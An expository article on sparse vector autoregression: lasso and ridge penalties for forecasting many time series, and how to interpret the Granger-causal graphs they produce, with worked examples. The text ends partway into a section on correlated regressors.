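# Sparse vector autoregression: lasso-type penalties for forecasting many related time series and estimating Granger-causal graphs

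## Vector autoregression and the problem of too many coefficients

A vector autoregression (VAR) is a linear model for forecasting several related time series together. Each series has its own equation, in which its next value depends on the recent past of every series, including its own. Macroeconomists use VARs to forecast output, prices and interest rates, and neuroscientists fit them to recordings from many brain regions. The number of coefficients grows with the square of the number of series, which makes large VARs difficult to estimate. A sparse VAR addresses this problem by adding a penalty to the fitting criterion that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. The remaining coefficients define a directed graph that shows which series help predict which.

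### The model

Write $y_t$ for the column of values that the $k$ series take at time $t$. A VAR with $p$ lags is

$$y_t = \nu + A_1 y_{t-1} + A_2 y_{t-2} + \dots + A_p y_{t-p} + u_t .$$

A lag is a value from an earlier period, so $y_{t-1}$ holds the first lag of every series and $y_{t-p}$ the $p$-th. The column $\nu$ holds $k$ intercepts. Each $A_\ell$ is a $k \times k$ matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the weight on the value of series $j$ from $\ell$ periods ago in the forecast of series $i$ now. The last term, $u_t$, is the innovation, the part of the new values that the past of the whole system does not predict. Innovations average zero and are uncorrelated across periods, though those of different series may well be correlated within the same period. The word "innovation" goes back at least to Sims (1980), whose *Macroeconomics and Reality* introduced VARs to macroeconomics.

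Read one row at a time, the matrix equation is $k$ ordinary regressions. The equation for series $i$ is

$$y_{i,t} = \nu_i + \sum_{\ell=1}^{p} \sum_{j=1}^{k} a^{(\ell)}_{ij}\, y_{j,t-\ell} + u_{i,t} ,$$

where $a^{(\ell)}_{ij}$ is the entry of $A_\ell$ just described. Every equation has the same $kp$ regressors on its right-hand side, and only the coefficients differ.

A small system with three series and one lag will serve as the running example. Its intercepts are zero and its coefficient matrix is

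$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.4 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} .$$

Half of each series' last value carries over to the next period. Series 1 also affects series 2 with weight 0.4, and series 2 affects series 3 with the same weight. Five of the nine coefficients are nonzero, so $s = 5$. Suppose the current values are 2, 1 and −1. The forecast for series 1 is 0.5 × 2 = 1.0. For series 2 it is 0.4 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.3, and for series 3 it is 0.4 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.1.

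If the next values are 1.3, 1.1 and 0.2, the forecast errors are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.3. Because the forecast used the true coefficients, these errors are exactly the innovations. Their squares average about 0.07. The mean squared forecast error (MSFE) is this average taken over all series and over many periods not used in the fitting. Even a forecaster who knew $A_1$ exactly could not reduce the MSFE below the average variance of the innovations.

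A VAR is stable if the effect of a shock dies out. In the example, a one-off shock of size 1 to series 1 leaves 0.5 in series 1 and 0.4 in series 2 one period later. After two periods it has reached series 3, with size 0.16, although $A_1$ has no direct coefficient from series 1 to series 3. The effect on series 3 peaks at 0.24 and falls below 0.03 by the tenth period. A one-lag VAR is stable exactly when every eigenvalue of $A_1$ is below 1 in absolute value; here all three equal 0.5. With more lags, one can stack the last $p$ periods into a single column, which turns the model into a one-lag VAR with a $kp \times kp$ coefficient matrix, called the companion matrix. The same eigenvalue test then applies to this matrix (Basu and Matteson, 2021, *A Survey of Estimation Methods for Sparse High-dimensional Time Series Models*).

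The stability of a VAR depends on all its coefficients together. If the example also includes a feedback of 0.8 from series 3 to series 1, every coefficient is still below 1, but the largest eigenvalue rises to about 1.004 and shocks grow instead of fading. In a stable VAR, the means and covariances settle and then stay constant over time, so past data can guide new forecasts.

### Least squares and its variance

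The standard way to estimate the coefficients is least squares, which chooses the values that minimise the sum of squared differences between the observed series and the model's one-step forecasts. Each coefficient appears in only one equation, so one can run the $k$ regressions separately.

Least squares estimates miss the true coefficients by some amount, because each sample contains its own innovations and the fit absorbs part of them. Every additional regressor gives the fit another way to do so. Textbook regression theory puts a number on the cost. With $m$ regressors, $T$ independent observations and normally distributed data, estimation error raises the expected squared error of a new forecast above the innovation variance by the fraction

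$$\frac{m}{T - m - 1} .$$

The formula is only a rough guide for a VAR, because the observations are dependent. It still shows how estimating more coefficients affects the forecast. The added forecast error is small when $m$ is a small fraction of $T$ and rises steeply as $m$ approaches $T$, even though the in-sample fit keeps improving. With 160 regressors and 195 observations, the average squared residual in the sample is only about 18% of the true innovation variance. The MSFE therefore has to be computed on data that were not used for fitting.

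For a VAR, $m$ is $kp$. In *High Dimensional Forecasting via Interpretable Vector Autoregression*, Nicholson, Wilms and colleagues (2020) fitted VARs with up to four lags to 168 quarterly US macroeconomic series and to three smaller selections of them. The data run from 1959 to 2007, with 195 observations per series. The table below gives their parameter counts, $pk^2$ lag coefficients plus $k$ intercepts, and adds the number of regressors per equation and the estimation error implied by the textbook formula. The added columns leave out the intercept and treat all 195 quarters as usable.

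| Series ($k$) | Parameters in all | Lag coefficients per equation | Implied rise in squared forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 410 | 40 | 26% |
| 20 | 1,620 | 80 | 70% |
| 40 | 6,440 | 160 | 470% |
| 168 | 113,064 | 672 | no unique estimate |

Each equation has 672 lag coefficients to estimate from 195 observations. This comparison matters more than the total of 113,064 coefficients, which is a little misleading alone because the 168 series together supply 168 × 195 = 32,760 data points. Each additional series adds $p$ regressors to every equation but no time periods.

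Besides its coefficients, a VAR has $k$ innovation variances and $k(k-1)/2$ innovation covariances. With these included, a one-lag model has 610 parameters for 20 series and 15,050 for 100, according to *Dynamic Factor Models* (2023), a history of a rival approach.

### When the estimate stops being unique

When $kp$ exceeds $T$, least squares has no unique solution. For example, suppose there is one observation, with an outcome of 2 and two regressors both equal to 1. The coefficient pairs (2, 0), (0, 2) and (102, −100) all fit perfectly, so the data provide no basis for choosing among them. But if the regressors in the next period are 1 and 0, the three pairs give forecasts of 2, 0 and 102.

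The same thing happens on a larger scale with the 168 US series. Least squares requires inverting the 672 × 672 matrix of cross-products of the regressors, but with 195 observations this matrix has rank at most 195. The coefficients of an equation can therefore move in at least 477 independent directions without changing the fit. *Oracle Inequalities for High Dimensional Vector Autoregressions* (2013) describes the design as singular "by construction", meaning that a different sample of the same size would not help. *Large Vector Auto Regressions* (2011) starts from the same problem and adds that structural breaks in an economy can make the usable sample shorter than the nominal one.

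Least squares forecasts become poor well before this point. In one simulation, Nicholson and colleagues generated data from a VAR with 40 series, four lags and no zero coefficients, and gave each method 195 observations. Least squares with the correct four lags had a mean squared forecast error of 1.63, while forecasting each series by its sample mean gave 0.89. Least squares with one lag gave 0.53, about a third of the four-lag error, even though it omits three quarters of the true coefficients.

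Cutting lags is not always enough, however. In another of their simulations, with 45 series and 100 observations, even the one-lag least squares model had an MSFE of 0.25, compared with 0.09 for the sample mean. The true process had up to five lags, so some of that error came from omitted lags rather than variance.

Least squares with many predictors also forecasts poorly on real data. Stock and Watson (2006), in *Forecasting and Now-Casting with Disparate Predictors*, forecast nine monthly US series up to a year ahead from 131 predictors. They used single-equation regressions rather than VARs, but with the same surplus of regressors. They required at least 174 observations for any regression on the full set, so least squares always had a unique solution. Its squared errors were still 2.16 times those of a simple average of small models, and it did not beat that average for any series at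 any horizon.

### Trading bias for variance

The expected squared error of an estimated coefficient is its variance plus the square of its bias. The variance measures how much the estimate changes from sample to sample, and the bias is the gap between the estimate's average over many samples and the true value. In the standard regression setting, least squares has no bias, so all of its error is variance. In a VAR, it has some bias in short samples, but variance is still the main problem when there are many regressors.

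Suppose a true coefficient is 0.1 and its least squares estimate is unbiased with a standard error of 0.2. The expected squared error of the estimate is 0.2² = 0.04. Using zero as the estimate, regardless of the data, gives a squared error of 0.1² = 0.01, a quarter as large. Multiplying the least squares estimate by 0.2 lowers the expected squared error slightly further, to 0.008.

For a coefficient of 0.4, like the cross-effects in the running example, an estimate of zero has a squared error of 0.16, four times that of least squares. Mild shrinkage still helps, and multiplying the least-squares estimate by 0.8 reduces the error from 0.04 to 0.032. The right amount of shrinkage therefore depends on how large the coefficient is compared with the noise in its estimate, and the forecaster knows neither exactly.

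Removing a coefficient that is truly zero adds no bias. In the running example, the equation for series 1 needs only one regressor, its own lag. If the three series were part of a system with 97 unrelated ones, that equation would still need only one regressor, but least squares would estimate 100 coefficients for it.

Stock and Watson recall the James–Stein result that, with three or more predictors, some shrinkage estimator has a lower total expected squared error than least squares whatever the true coefficients are. The result assumes independent normal errors and regressors unaffected by past errors. The second condition fails in a VAR, where the regressors are past values of the series themselves, so the result does not prove that shrinkage must do better there. It is still a reason not to prefer least squares merely because it is unbiased. Sims pointed out in 1980 that in large models,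 restricted estimators can easily forecast better than unrestricted ones even when the restrictions are false, provided they are not very false. Lasso and ridge penalties impose such restrictions by degrees.

### From lag selection to the lasso

The large economic models of the day were kept to a manageable size by excluding many variables from many equations, often on thin theoretical grounds. Sims proposed VARs in reaction, to let every variable enter every equation. He used the phrase about "profligate" parameterization to describe his own strategy, as opposed to a parsimonious one, though later writers often quote it as a complaint about VARs. A page later, he warns that the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of variables and soon uses up the information in the data.

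His own application was a small system of six quarterly series with four lags. It had 24 lag coefficients per equation, 144 in total, and he fitted it to 27 years of US data and 19 years of West German data. He wrote that larger systems would need some further constraint, and that the best way to find one was "very much an open problem".

The usual remedy was to keep the lag order $p$ small. An information criterion does this by adding a penalty for each parameter to a measure of misfit (the log determinant of the residual covariance matrix). One then chooses the $p$ with the lowest total. The penalty per parameter is $2/T$ in Akaike's criterion (AIC), $2\log\log T/T$ in the Hannan–Quinn criterion and $\log T/T$ in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). With 195 observations, the BIC penalty is about 2.6 times the AIC penalty.

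AIC, BIC and Hannan–Quinn are each unreliable in some settings. Hellstern and Shojaie (2025), in *Order Selection in Vector Autoregression by Mean Square Information Criterion*, simulated a single series with two lags and found that AIC picked the right order only about 60% of the time at 2,000 observations, with little improvement at 5,000. With ten series and three lags, AIC was almost always right from 2,000 observations on, but few macroeconomic data sets come close to that length. In the same setting, BIC and Hannan–Quinn did poorly in small samples, although they find the true order in the limit.

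Even a better criterion for choosing the lag order would leave too many coefficients in a large system, because changing the order by one adds or removes $k^2$ coefficients together, or 28,224 for the 168 US series. With a single lag, each equation still has 168 regressors and only 195 observations. Large systems need a way to drop individual coefficients, but trying every combination is infeasible. There are $2^{pk^2}$ possible sets of nonzero coefficients, which is 512 for the running example and a number with tens of thousands of digits for the US data.

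Economists therefore turned to other restrictions. Factor models, which date from the late 1970s, summarise many series by a few common components. Bayesian VARs, which Robert Litterman developed from 1979, pull the coefficients towards simple values, more strongly for distant lags. Neither approach sets individual coefficients to exactly zero in its standard form.

The lasso replaces the search over possible sets of nonzero coefficients with a single convex optimisation problem for each penalty strength, which remains solvable when $kp$ is far larger than $T$. Robert Tibshirani introduced it for ordinary regression in 1996, and more than one group applied it to VARs about a decade later. *Sparse Causal Discovery in Multivariate Time Series* (2009) credits Valdés-Sosa and colleagues with first combining the two, in 2005, for models with one lag. Basu and Matteson trace the "lasso-VAR" to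 work by Hsu and colleagues in 2008.

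## What a Granger-causal graph says and does not say

The lasso sets some coefficients of a VAR to exactly zero, and an analyst can draw the others as arrows between series. An arrow from series $j$ to series $i$ means that the past of $j$ improves the forecast of $i$, a meaning that goes back to a definition by the economist Clive Granger. People who use the graphs often want to know how series $i$ would respond if someone changed series $j$, and an arrow that is correct about prediction can still mislead them about that response.

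### Granger's definition

Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, began with an ideal forecaster who has all the information in the universe up to the previous period. Call this information $U$, and write $U - Y$ for the same information without the series $Y$. Let $\sigma^2(X \mid U)$ be the error variance of the best forecast of $X$ from $U$. Then $Y$ causes $X$ if

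$$\sigma^2(X \mid U) < \sigma^2(X \mid U - Y) .$$

No forecaster has $U$, so Granger replaced it with a chosen set $D$ of series and replaced the best forecast with the best linear forecast. He called the result "linear causality in mean with respect to a specified set D". *Granger causality*, a later appraisal of the concept, describes dropping variables from a chosen set as a workaround for a definition that nobody could apply directly, and warns that this workaround has its own drawbacks.

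In a VAR, $D$ is the set of $k$ series in the model, and the definition becomes a condition on the coefficients. There is no edge from series $j$ to series $i$ exactly when

$$a^{(1)}_{ij} = a^{(2)}_{ij} = \dots = a^{(p)}_{ij} = 0 .$$

The forecast of series $i$ that uses every series has the innovation $u_{i,t}$ as its error. If all $p$ coefficients on series $j$ are zero, this forecast does not use series $j$, so dropping $j$ leaves the error variance unchanged. If any of them is not zero, a forecast without series $j$ has to estimate its contribution from the other series. The estimate cannot be perfect as long as no innovation is an exact combination of the others, so the error variance rises. *On the sensitivity of Granger Causality to errors-in-variables, linear transformations and subsampling* (Anderson, Deistler and Dufour, 2017) gives the corresponding condition for two blocks of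 series, which is a block of zeros in every lag matrix.

A single nonzero coefficient at any lag creates an edge, so a model can have sparse coefficients and a dense graph. In a four-lag VAR with 70% of its coefficients at zero in random positions, only about 24% of the pairs (0.7⁴) would lack an edge. This is one reason to use group penalties, which set the coefficients for all lags of a pair to zero together.

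The running example has one lag, so its graph follows directly from the off-diagonal entries of $A_1$:

$$1 \longrightarrow 2 \longrightarrow 3$$

Each series also depends on its own past, but most graphs leave out these self-loops. A nonzero entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives an arrow from $j$ to $i$, which is easy to read backwards.

The definition determines whether an edge exists, but not how strong it is. *Granger Causality in Multi-variate Time Series* (Siggiridou and Kugiumtzis, 2015) measures strength with the conditional Granger causality index. This is the logarithm of the ratio of the error variance without series $j$ to the error variance with it, where both models include all the other series. Suppose the innovations in the running example are independent and have variance 1. Dropping series 2 raises the error variance for series 3 from 1 to about 1.20, so the index of the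 edge from 2 to 3 is ln 1.20, or about 0.18. Dropping series 1 leaves the error variance for series 3 at 1, so the index from 1 to 3 is zero.

### Pairwise and conditional analysis

Many studies test the series two at a time. In the running example, a pairwise test of series 1 and 3 finds an edge that the full model does not have. Without series 2, one can substitute its equation into the equation for series 3, which gives

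$$y_{3,t} = y_{3,t-1} - 0.25\, y_{3,t-2} + 0.16\, y_{1,t-2} + \text{noise} .$$

Series 1 now has a coefficient of 0.16 at the second lag because its past carries information about the missing series 2. The error variances show the same effect.

| Series whose past the forecaster uses | Error variance for series 3 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.26 |
| 1 and 3 | 1.20 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.00 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1.00 |

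Series 1 improves the forecast only when series 2 is left out. This is an exact property of the process, so a longer sample would make the pairwise edge easier to detect, not remove it. In a longer chain of ten series, where each affects only the next, a conditional graph has 9 edges, while a pairwise graph has up to 45, one from each series to every later one.

Pairwise tests have the advantage of needing few coefficients. With four lags, a pairwise equation has eight, while the conditional equation for the 168 US series has 672. A sparsity penalty makes the conditional analysis possible at this size, although the estimated graph will have errors of its own.

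### Indirect effects

The missing edge from series 1 to series 3 concerns forecasts one period ahead. For two periods ahead, the forecast applies $A_1$ twice:

$$A_1^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.40 & 0.25 & 0 \\ 0.16 & 0.40 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix} .$$

The entry in row 3, column 1 is 0.16, the amount that a shock to series 1 adds to series 3 after two periods. Series 1 therefore helps to predict series 3 two periods ahead, even when the forecaster also has series 2, because the current value of series 2 does not yet reflect the latest change in series 1. The error variance is 1.41 with series 1 and about 1.44 without it.

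To find the total effect of one series on another, an analyst should therefore follow the paths in the graph, not just look for a single edge. If no directed path leads from $j$ to $i$, series $j$ does not help forecast series $i$ at any horizon once the other series are included. If there is a path, series $j$ usually helps at some horizon, but the effects along different paths can cancel. Suppose a fourth series also has a carry-over of 0.5, depends on series 1 with weight 0.4, and affects series 3 with weight −0.4. The path through this series contributes −0.16 at two periods and cancels the effect of the original path at that horizon and every later one.

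### Hidden drivers

Conditional analysis removes a misleading edge only if the series responsible for it is in the model. Consider a driver $z_t$ that nobody records. It is pure noise with variance 1, and it reaches series 1 after one period and series 2 after two:

$$y_{1,t} = z_{t-1} + e_{1,t} , \qquad y_{2,t} = z_{t-2} + e_{2,t} .$$

The terms $e_{1,t}$ and $e_{2,t}$ are independent noise, also with variance 1. Neither observed series has any effect on the other. But $y_{1,t-1}$ and $y_{2,t}$ both contain $z_{t-2}$, so the best forecast of series 2 is 0.5 times the last value of series 1. This forecast lowers the error variance from 2 to 1.5, so the graph has an edge from 1 to 2 but no edge from 2 to 1. If someone set series 1 to any value, series 2 would be unaffected. *Time, Frequency & Time-Varying Causality Measures in Neuroscience* (2017) gives neuroscientists the same warning about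 two signals driven by a third.

The edges in the graph depend on the timing of the driver $z_t$ and on whether it persists. If $z_t$ reached both series in the same period, the graph would have no edge between them, but their innovations would be correlated. If it also persisted from one period to the next, each series would help to predict the other, and the graph would have edges in both directions.

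Granger described a similar case in 1969, as an example of the "silly answers" that his definition can seem to give. An unobserved series $A$ affects $X$ one period later, and $Y$ and $Z$ are two noisy readings of $A$. Each reading causes $X$ when analyzed with $X$ alone. Both still count as causes when $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ are analyzed together, although Granger wrote that neither would. If $A$ is pure noise and every variance is 1, the error variance for $X$ is 1.50 with one reading and 1.33 with two, so each reading improves the forecast and keeps its edge to $X$ in the graph. Granger's remedy of adding $A$ to the set still works, because it removes both edges.

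An unobserved variable can also hide a real effect. Suppose demand pressure $d$, which the analyst does not observe, raises output growth one for one in the next period, and the central bank's interest rate $r$ lowers it one for one. If the bank always sets $r = d$, the two effects cancel and only noise remains in output growth. The graph then has no edge from the interest rate to output growth, although raising the rate for any other reason would reduce growth.

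It is sometimes possible to allow for hidden series. *Causal Inference by Identification of Vector Autoregressive Processes with Hidden Components* (2014) studies a one-lag VAR in which only some of the series are observed. It proves that the data determine the coefficients among the observed series if the noise terms are independent and not normally distributed, and the coefficients satisfy a further condition that rules out special cases. The paper describes the usual practice as regressing the present on the past and interpreting the resulting matrix causally. When applied only to the observed series, this regression does not recover the coefficients in general.

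### Measurement error and slow sampling

Noisy measurements can add edges too. Anderson and colleagues considered a case in which one series affects another but is not affected by it. Noise in measuring the driving series generally creates a reverse edge, because the affected series then carries extra information about the driver's true value. Noise in measuring only the affected series does not create one.

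They also proved that a little noise distorts the forecasts only a little, and the running example shows the same. If series 1 has measurement noise with variance 1, equal to that of its innovation, series 2 starts to help predict the measured series 1, but it reduces the error variance by less than 0.1%, too little to detect in most samples. If series 2 is measured with noise instead, the model controls for it only partly, and the edge from 1 to 3 partly returns.

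Recording delays can reverse the direction of an edge. Suppose series 2 affects series 1 after two periods, but a statistical office records series 2 three periods late. The recorded series 2 then follows series 1 by one period, so the edge points from 1 to 2. Anderson and colleagues use this example to show why filters that delay a series can create false edges.

The graph also depends on the sampling rate. If series follow a one-lag VAR with coefficient matrix $A_1$ but are observed only every $m$-th period, the observed series also follow a one-lag VAR, with coefficient matrix $A_1^m$. An entry can be zero in one of these matrices and nonzero in the other. Observing the running example every second period gives the matrix $A_1^2$ above, which has an edge from series 1 to series 3 even though the effect is indirect in the original model.

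It can also remove an edge. *Identifiability and Estimation of Structural Vector Autoregressive Models* (Tank, Fox and Shojaie, 2017) gives an example with two series in which series 2 affects series 1 and the innovations are independent with variance 1. The first matrix below contains the true coefficients. (The paper prints the last entry as −0.5, but its results require −0.8.) The other two are the coefficients and the innovation covariance that an analyst finds from only every second observation.

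$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.5 \\ 0 & -0.8 \end{pmatrix} , \qquad A_1^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix} , \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1.89 & -0.4 \\ -0.4 & 1.64 \end{pmatrix} .$$

The edge has disappeared, and the innovations, which were independent, now have a correlation of about −0.23. A system with no edges, a carry-over of 0.8 in each series and suitably correlated innovations would have exactly the same means and covariances, so we cannot tell from these alone what happened.

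The distinction matters in practice because cost or technology often determines how frequently data are recorded. Tank and colleagues mention quarterly GDP, whose links with other indicators may operate within weeks, and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which is slow compared with neural activity. They proved that an analyst who knows $m$ can recover the original coefficients from the slow data if the underlying shocks are independent and have distinct, asymmetric, non-normal distributions. The shapes of these distributions provide information that the covariances lack.

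*Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series with Proxy Variables* (2023) instead uses observed values as proxies for the unobserved ones between them. In simulations with five series and 600 to 1,200 observations, sampled every two to five periods, the method found more true edges and fewer false ones than two earlier corrections for slow sampling. But long gaps between observations weaken the correlations it relies on.

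### Edges within a period

A separate graph shows the correlation remaining among the innovations. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the innovations and $\Omega = \Sigma^{-1}$. The graph joins series $i$ and $j$ with a line without an arrowhead when $\omega_{ij}$ is not zero. If $\omega_{ij}$ is zero, the innovations of $i$ and $j$ are uncorrelated after accounting for the innovations of all the other series. If the innovations are normally distributed, those of $i$ and $j$ are then also independent given the others.

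The inverse separates direct links from indirect ones, much as conditional analysis does for lagged effects. Suppose that, within a single period, series 2 takes half of the innovation of series 1 and series 3 takes half of the innovation of series 2, each with independent noise of variance 1. Then

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0.25 \\ 0.5 & 1.25 & 0.625 \\ 0.25 & 0.625 & 1.3125 \end{pmatrix} , \qquad \Omega = \begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & -0.5 & 0 \\ -0.5 & 1.25 & -0.5 \\ 0 & -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix} .$$

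All three innovations are correlated with one another, but their inverse covariance matrix has a zero in the entry for series 1 and 3, so the graph has an edge between 1 and 2 and another between 2 and 3, but none between 1 and 3.

The lines have no direction because a covariance matrix contains no information about order within the period. A chain from 3 to 2 to 1, with suitable weights, would give the same $\Sigma$. A line between two series also does not always mean that one affects the other. If series 1 and 2 have independent innovations and both affect series 3 within the period, each with weight 0.5, then $\omega_{12}$ is 0.25, so a line joins 1 and 2.

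Economists who want to draw arrows between series within the same period usually assume an order in which the series can affect one another, and even three series allow six orders. Tank and colleagues explain that non-normal shocks can make this assumption unnecessary.

Granger defined "instantaneous causality" as the case in which the current value of one series improves the prediction of another's current value. He doubted that most of it was real, and thought it often arose because the data were recorded too infrequently or because relevant series were left out. He suggested that in many economic settings it would disappear with more frequent data. If he was right, many lines in the undirected graph reflect lagged effects shorter than the sampling interval, or omitted series that drive both of the connected ones.

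### Nonlinear effects

Granger's other concession was to use linear forecasts. Suppose series 1 is standard normal noise and series 2 equals the square of its previous value plus independent noise of variance 1:

$$y_{2,t} = y_{1,t-1}^2 + u_{2,t} .$$

Large values of series 1, positive or negative, raise the next value of series 2. The positive and negative cases offset each other in a linear regression, so the coefficient is exactly zero and the graph from a linear VAR has no edge from series 1 to series 2. The linear VAR forecasts series 2 with an error variance of 3, while a forecast that uses the square of the last value of series 1 has an error variance of 1.

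*Interpretable Models for Granger Causality Using Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Marcinkevičs and Vogt, 2021) keeps the form of a VAR but lets the coefficients vary with the data. For each lag, a neural network takes the values of the $k$ series at that lag and returns a $k \times k$ coefficient matrix, which multiplies the same values. In the example above, the network could return $y_{1,t-1}$ as the coefficient on series 1, and multiplying it by $y_{1,t-1}$ would give the required square.

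Training minimises the squared forecast error plus two penalties. The first combines the lasso and ridge penalties on the coefficients. The second penalises changes in the coefficient matrices from one period to the next. If it is strong enough to keep the matrices constant, the model reduces to a penalised linear VAR.

The strength of an edge is the median absolute coefficient over time, at the lag where this median is largest. A coefficient that changes sign therefore does not cancel out. In the example, the coefficient averages zero, but its median absolute value is about 0.67. These strengths are never exactly zero, so Marcinkevičs and Vogt need a cut-off to decide which edges to keep. They train a second model on the data in reverse time order, where they expect the arrows to flip, and choose the cut-off at which the first graph best matches the second with its arrows reversed.

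The tests used three kinds of simulated data, each with a known graph. The Lorenz 96 data come from a system of equations used in weather research, with 20 series and 500 observations. A higher forcing constant $F$ makes the system more nonlinear. The fMRI data simulate activity in 15 brain regions, with only 200 observations, and the Lotka–Volterra data simulate populations of predators and prey. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of true edges found and the share of absent edges left out, so a graph with no edges would score 0.5.

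| Simulated data | Linear VAR | Marcinkevičs and Vogt | Best other neural method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz 96, $F = 10$ | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Lorenz 96, $F = 40$ | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| fMRI | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Lotka–Volterra | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.83 |

The linear VAR did fairly well on the mildly nonlinear system and poorly elsewhere. The new method most clearly beat other neural networks at telling positive effects from negative ones. On the predator–prey data, it scored 0.93 for positive effects and 1.00 for negative ones. The linear VAR estimated the graph poorly on these data but still scored 0.85 and 0.78, better than most of the other neural networks.

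These results are weak evidence of how a sparse linear VAR would compare, because the linear competitor used ordinary significance tests with no penalty. Marcinkevičs and Vogt also tuned the methods' settings to score well against the true graph, which is unknown for real data. The later neural method in *Jacobian Granger Causal Neural Networks for Analysis of Stationary and Nonstationary Data* (2022) matched other approaches on many test systems and beat them on some, so the choice of neural network still seems open. Allowing for nonlinearity also doesn't correct for hidden drivers or slow sampling.

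### From prediction to intervention

An intervention replaces the equation for series $j$ with a chosen value, regardless of the series' past, and leaves the other equations unchanged. In the running example, raising series 1 by 1 for one period would then have the same effects on series 2 and 3 as a one-off shock of that size.

This reading assumes that the model includes every series that drives two or more of the others. It also assumes that the data are sampled often enough to separate cause from effect, that the recorded dates are right, and that measurement noise is small. The equations must have roughly the right form and enough lags.

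A further assumption is that the other equations stay the same when someone intervenes. Past data cannot establish this if nobody intervened while they were collected. Firms and households may respond differently to an interest rate once they know that the central bank has changed how it sets the rate. Randomly changing one series would test the assumption directly, but this is rarely possible in a national economy.

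Granger later became more cautious about the word "causal". By 1977 he was describing such series as "temporally related", and in his 2003 Nobel lecture he said that "many ridiculous papers appeared" after his definition.

Forecasting needs much weaker assumptions. In the hidden-driver example, changing series 1 would not change series 2, but including the edge from series 1 to series 2 lowers the MSFE from 2 to 1.5 as long as the driver keeps affecting series 1 first.

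## Lasso and ridge penalties on the coefficients

Lasso and ridge penalties both shrink the coefficients of a VAR towards zero, which adds some bias but reduces variance. Only the lasso sets some coefficients to exactly zero, because its penalty has a corner at zero, where the ridge penalty is smooth. An analyst who wants a Granger-causal graph from ridge therefore has to choose a cut-off by hand, below which coefficients count as zero.

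### The two objectives

Take the equation for one series, $y_{i,t}$. Its $m = kp$ regressors are the last $p$ values of every series. Number them $x_{1,t}, \dots, x_{m,t}$ and call their coefficients $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_m$. If every series has mean zero, the equation needs no intercept. The lasso estimate minimises

$$\frac{1}{2T}\sum_{t}\Big(y_{i,t}-\sum_{j=1}^{m}\beta_j x_{j,t}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{m}|\beta_j| ,$$

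and the ridge estimate minimises

$$\frac{1}{2T}\sum_{t}\Big(y_{i,t}-\sum_{j=1}^{m}\beta_j x_{j,t}\Big)^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\beta_j^2 .$$

The factors of one half only keep later formulas short. Papers scale the squared errors differently, so the same value of λ can be a weak penalty in one paper and a strong one in another.

With λ = 0, both objectives reduce to least squares. Ridge has a unique solution for any positive λ, even with the 672 regressors and 195 observations of the US data. The lasso solution is also unique in most data sets, and it then has no more nonzero coefficients than there are observations.

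### Subtracting and dividing

Suppose that the regressors are standardised, with mean 0 and variance 1, and uncorrelated in the sample. The least squares estimate of $\beta_j$ is then $b_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t x_{j,t}\,y_{i,t}$, and multiplying out the squares turns the first term of both objectives into a constant plus $\frac{1}{2}\sum_j(\beta_j - b_j)^2$. Each coefficient now has its own small problem. For the lasso, it is to minimise

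$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\beta_j-b_j)^2+\lambda|\beta_j| .$$

For positive $\beta_j$ the slope of this function is $\beta_j - b_j + \lambda$, which is zero at $b_j - \lambda$. That solution is positive only if $b_j$ is larger than λ. For negative $\beta_j$ the solution is $b_j + \lambda$, which requires $b_j$ to be below −λ. Between −λ and λ neither solution exists, and the minimum is at zero. Ridge has the slope $\beta_j - b_j + \lambda\beta_j$ everywhere, so the two rules are

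$$\hat\beta_j^{\text{lasso}}=\operatorname{sign}(b_j)\,\max(|b_j|-\lambda,\,0), \qquad \hat\beta_j^{\text{ridge}}=\frac{b_j}{1+\lambda} .$$

The table shows both penalties applied to three coefficients, with λ = 0.08 for the lasso and λ = 0.25 for ridge, so ridge divides each coefficient by 1.25.

| Least squares | Lasso | Ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| −0.04 | 0 | −0.032 |

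Ridge shrinks every coefficient by a fifth. The lasso subtracts a fixed amount from each, which removes 16% of the first, 80% of the second and all of the third.

Unlike ridge, the lasso can keep a coefficient at exactly zero when $b_j$ is nonzero. Moving the coefficient from zero to a small value δ in the direction of $b_j$ lowers the squared-error term by about $|b_j|\delta$. The lasso penalty rises by λδ, so the move does not lower the total objective if $|b_j|$ is at most λ. The ridge penalty rises by only $\lambda\delta^2/2$, which is less than $|b_j|\delta$ for small δ, so a small enough move always lowers the objective.

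### Putting the series on a common scale

Lasso and ridge estimates depend on the units of the regressors. If an interest rate of 5 per cent is recorded as 0.05 instead of 5, its least squares coefficient becomes 100 times as large and the forecasts stay the same. But the lasso penalty on that coefficient also becomes 100 times as large, and the ridge penalty 10,000 times as large, so the penalized fit may lose an effect that it would keep if the rate were recorded as 5. For an uncorrelated regressor with variance $v$, the lasso shrinks the least squares coefficient toward zero by $\lambda/v$, and ridge divides it by $1+\lambda/v$.

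Analysts therefore subtract each series' mean and divide by its standard deviation before fitting. To return to the original units, they multiply each coefficient by the standard deviation of the predicted series and divide by that of the regressor. Zero coefficients stay zero, so the graph does not change. The intercept can then be calculated from the means and the rescaled coefficients. In a forecasting exercise, the means and standard deviations should come from the fitting sample alone, because otherwise the forecast uses information from the future.

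Standardising also means assuming that a typical movement in one series is as likely to matter as a typical movement in any other. It makes little sense for a trending series, because the standard deviation depends on the sample's length.

### Correlated regressors

Lags of related series are usually correlated. For example, if a series carries 0.9 of its value into the next period, its first and second lags have a correlation of 0.9.

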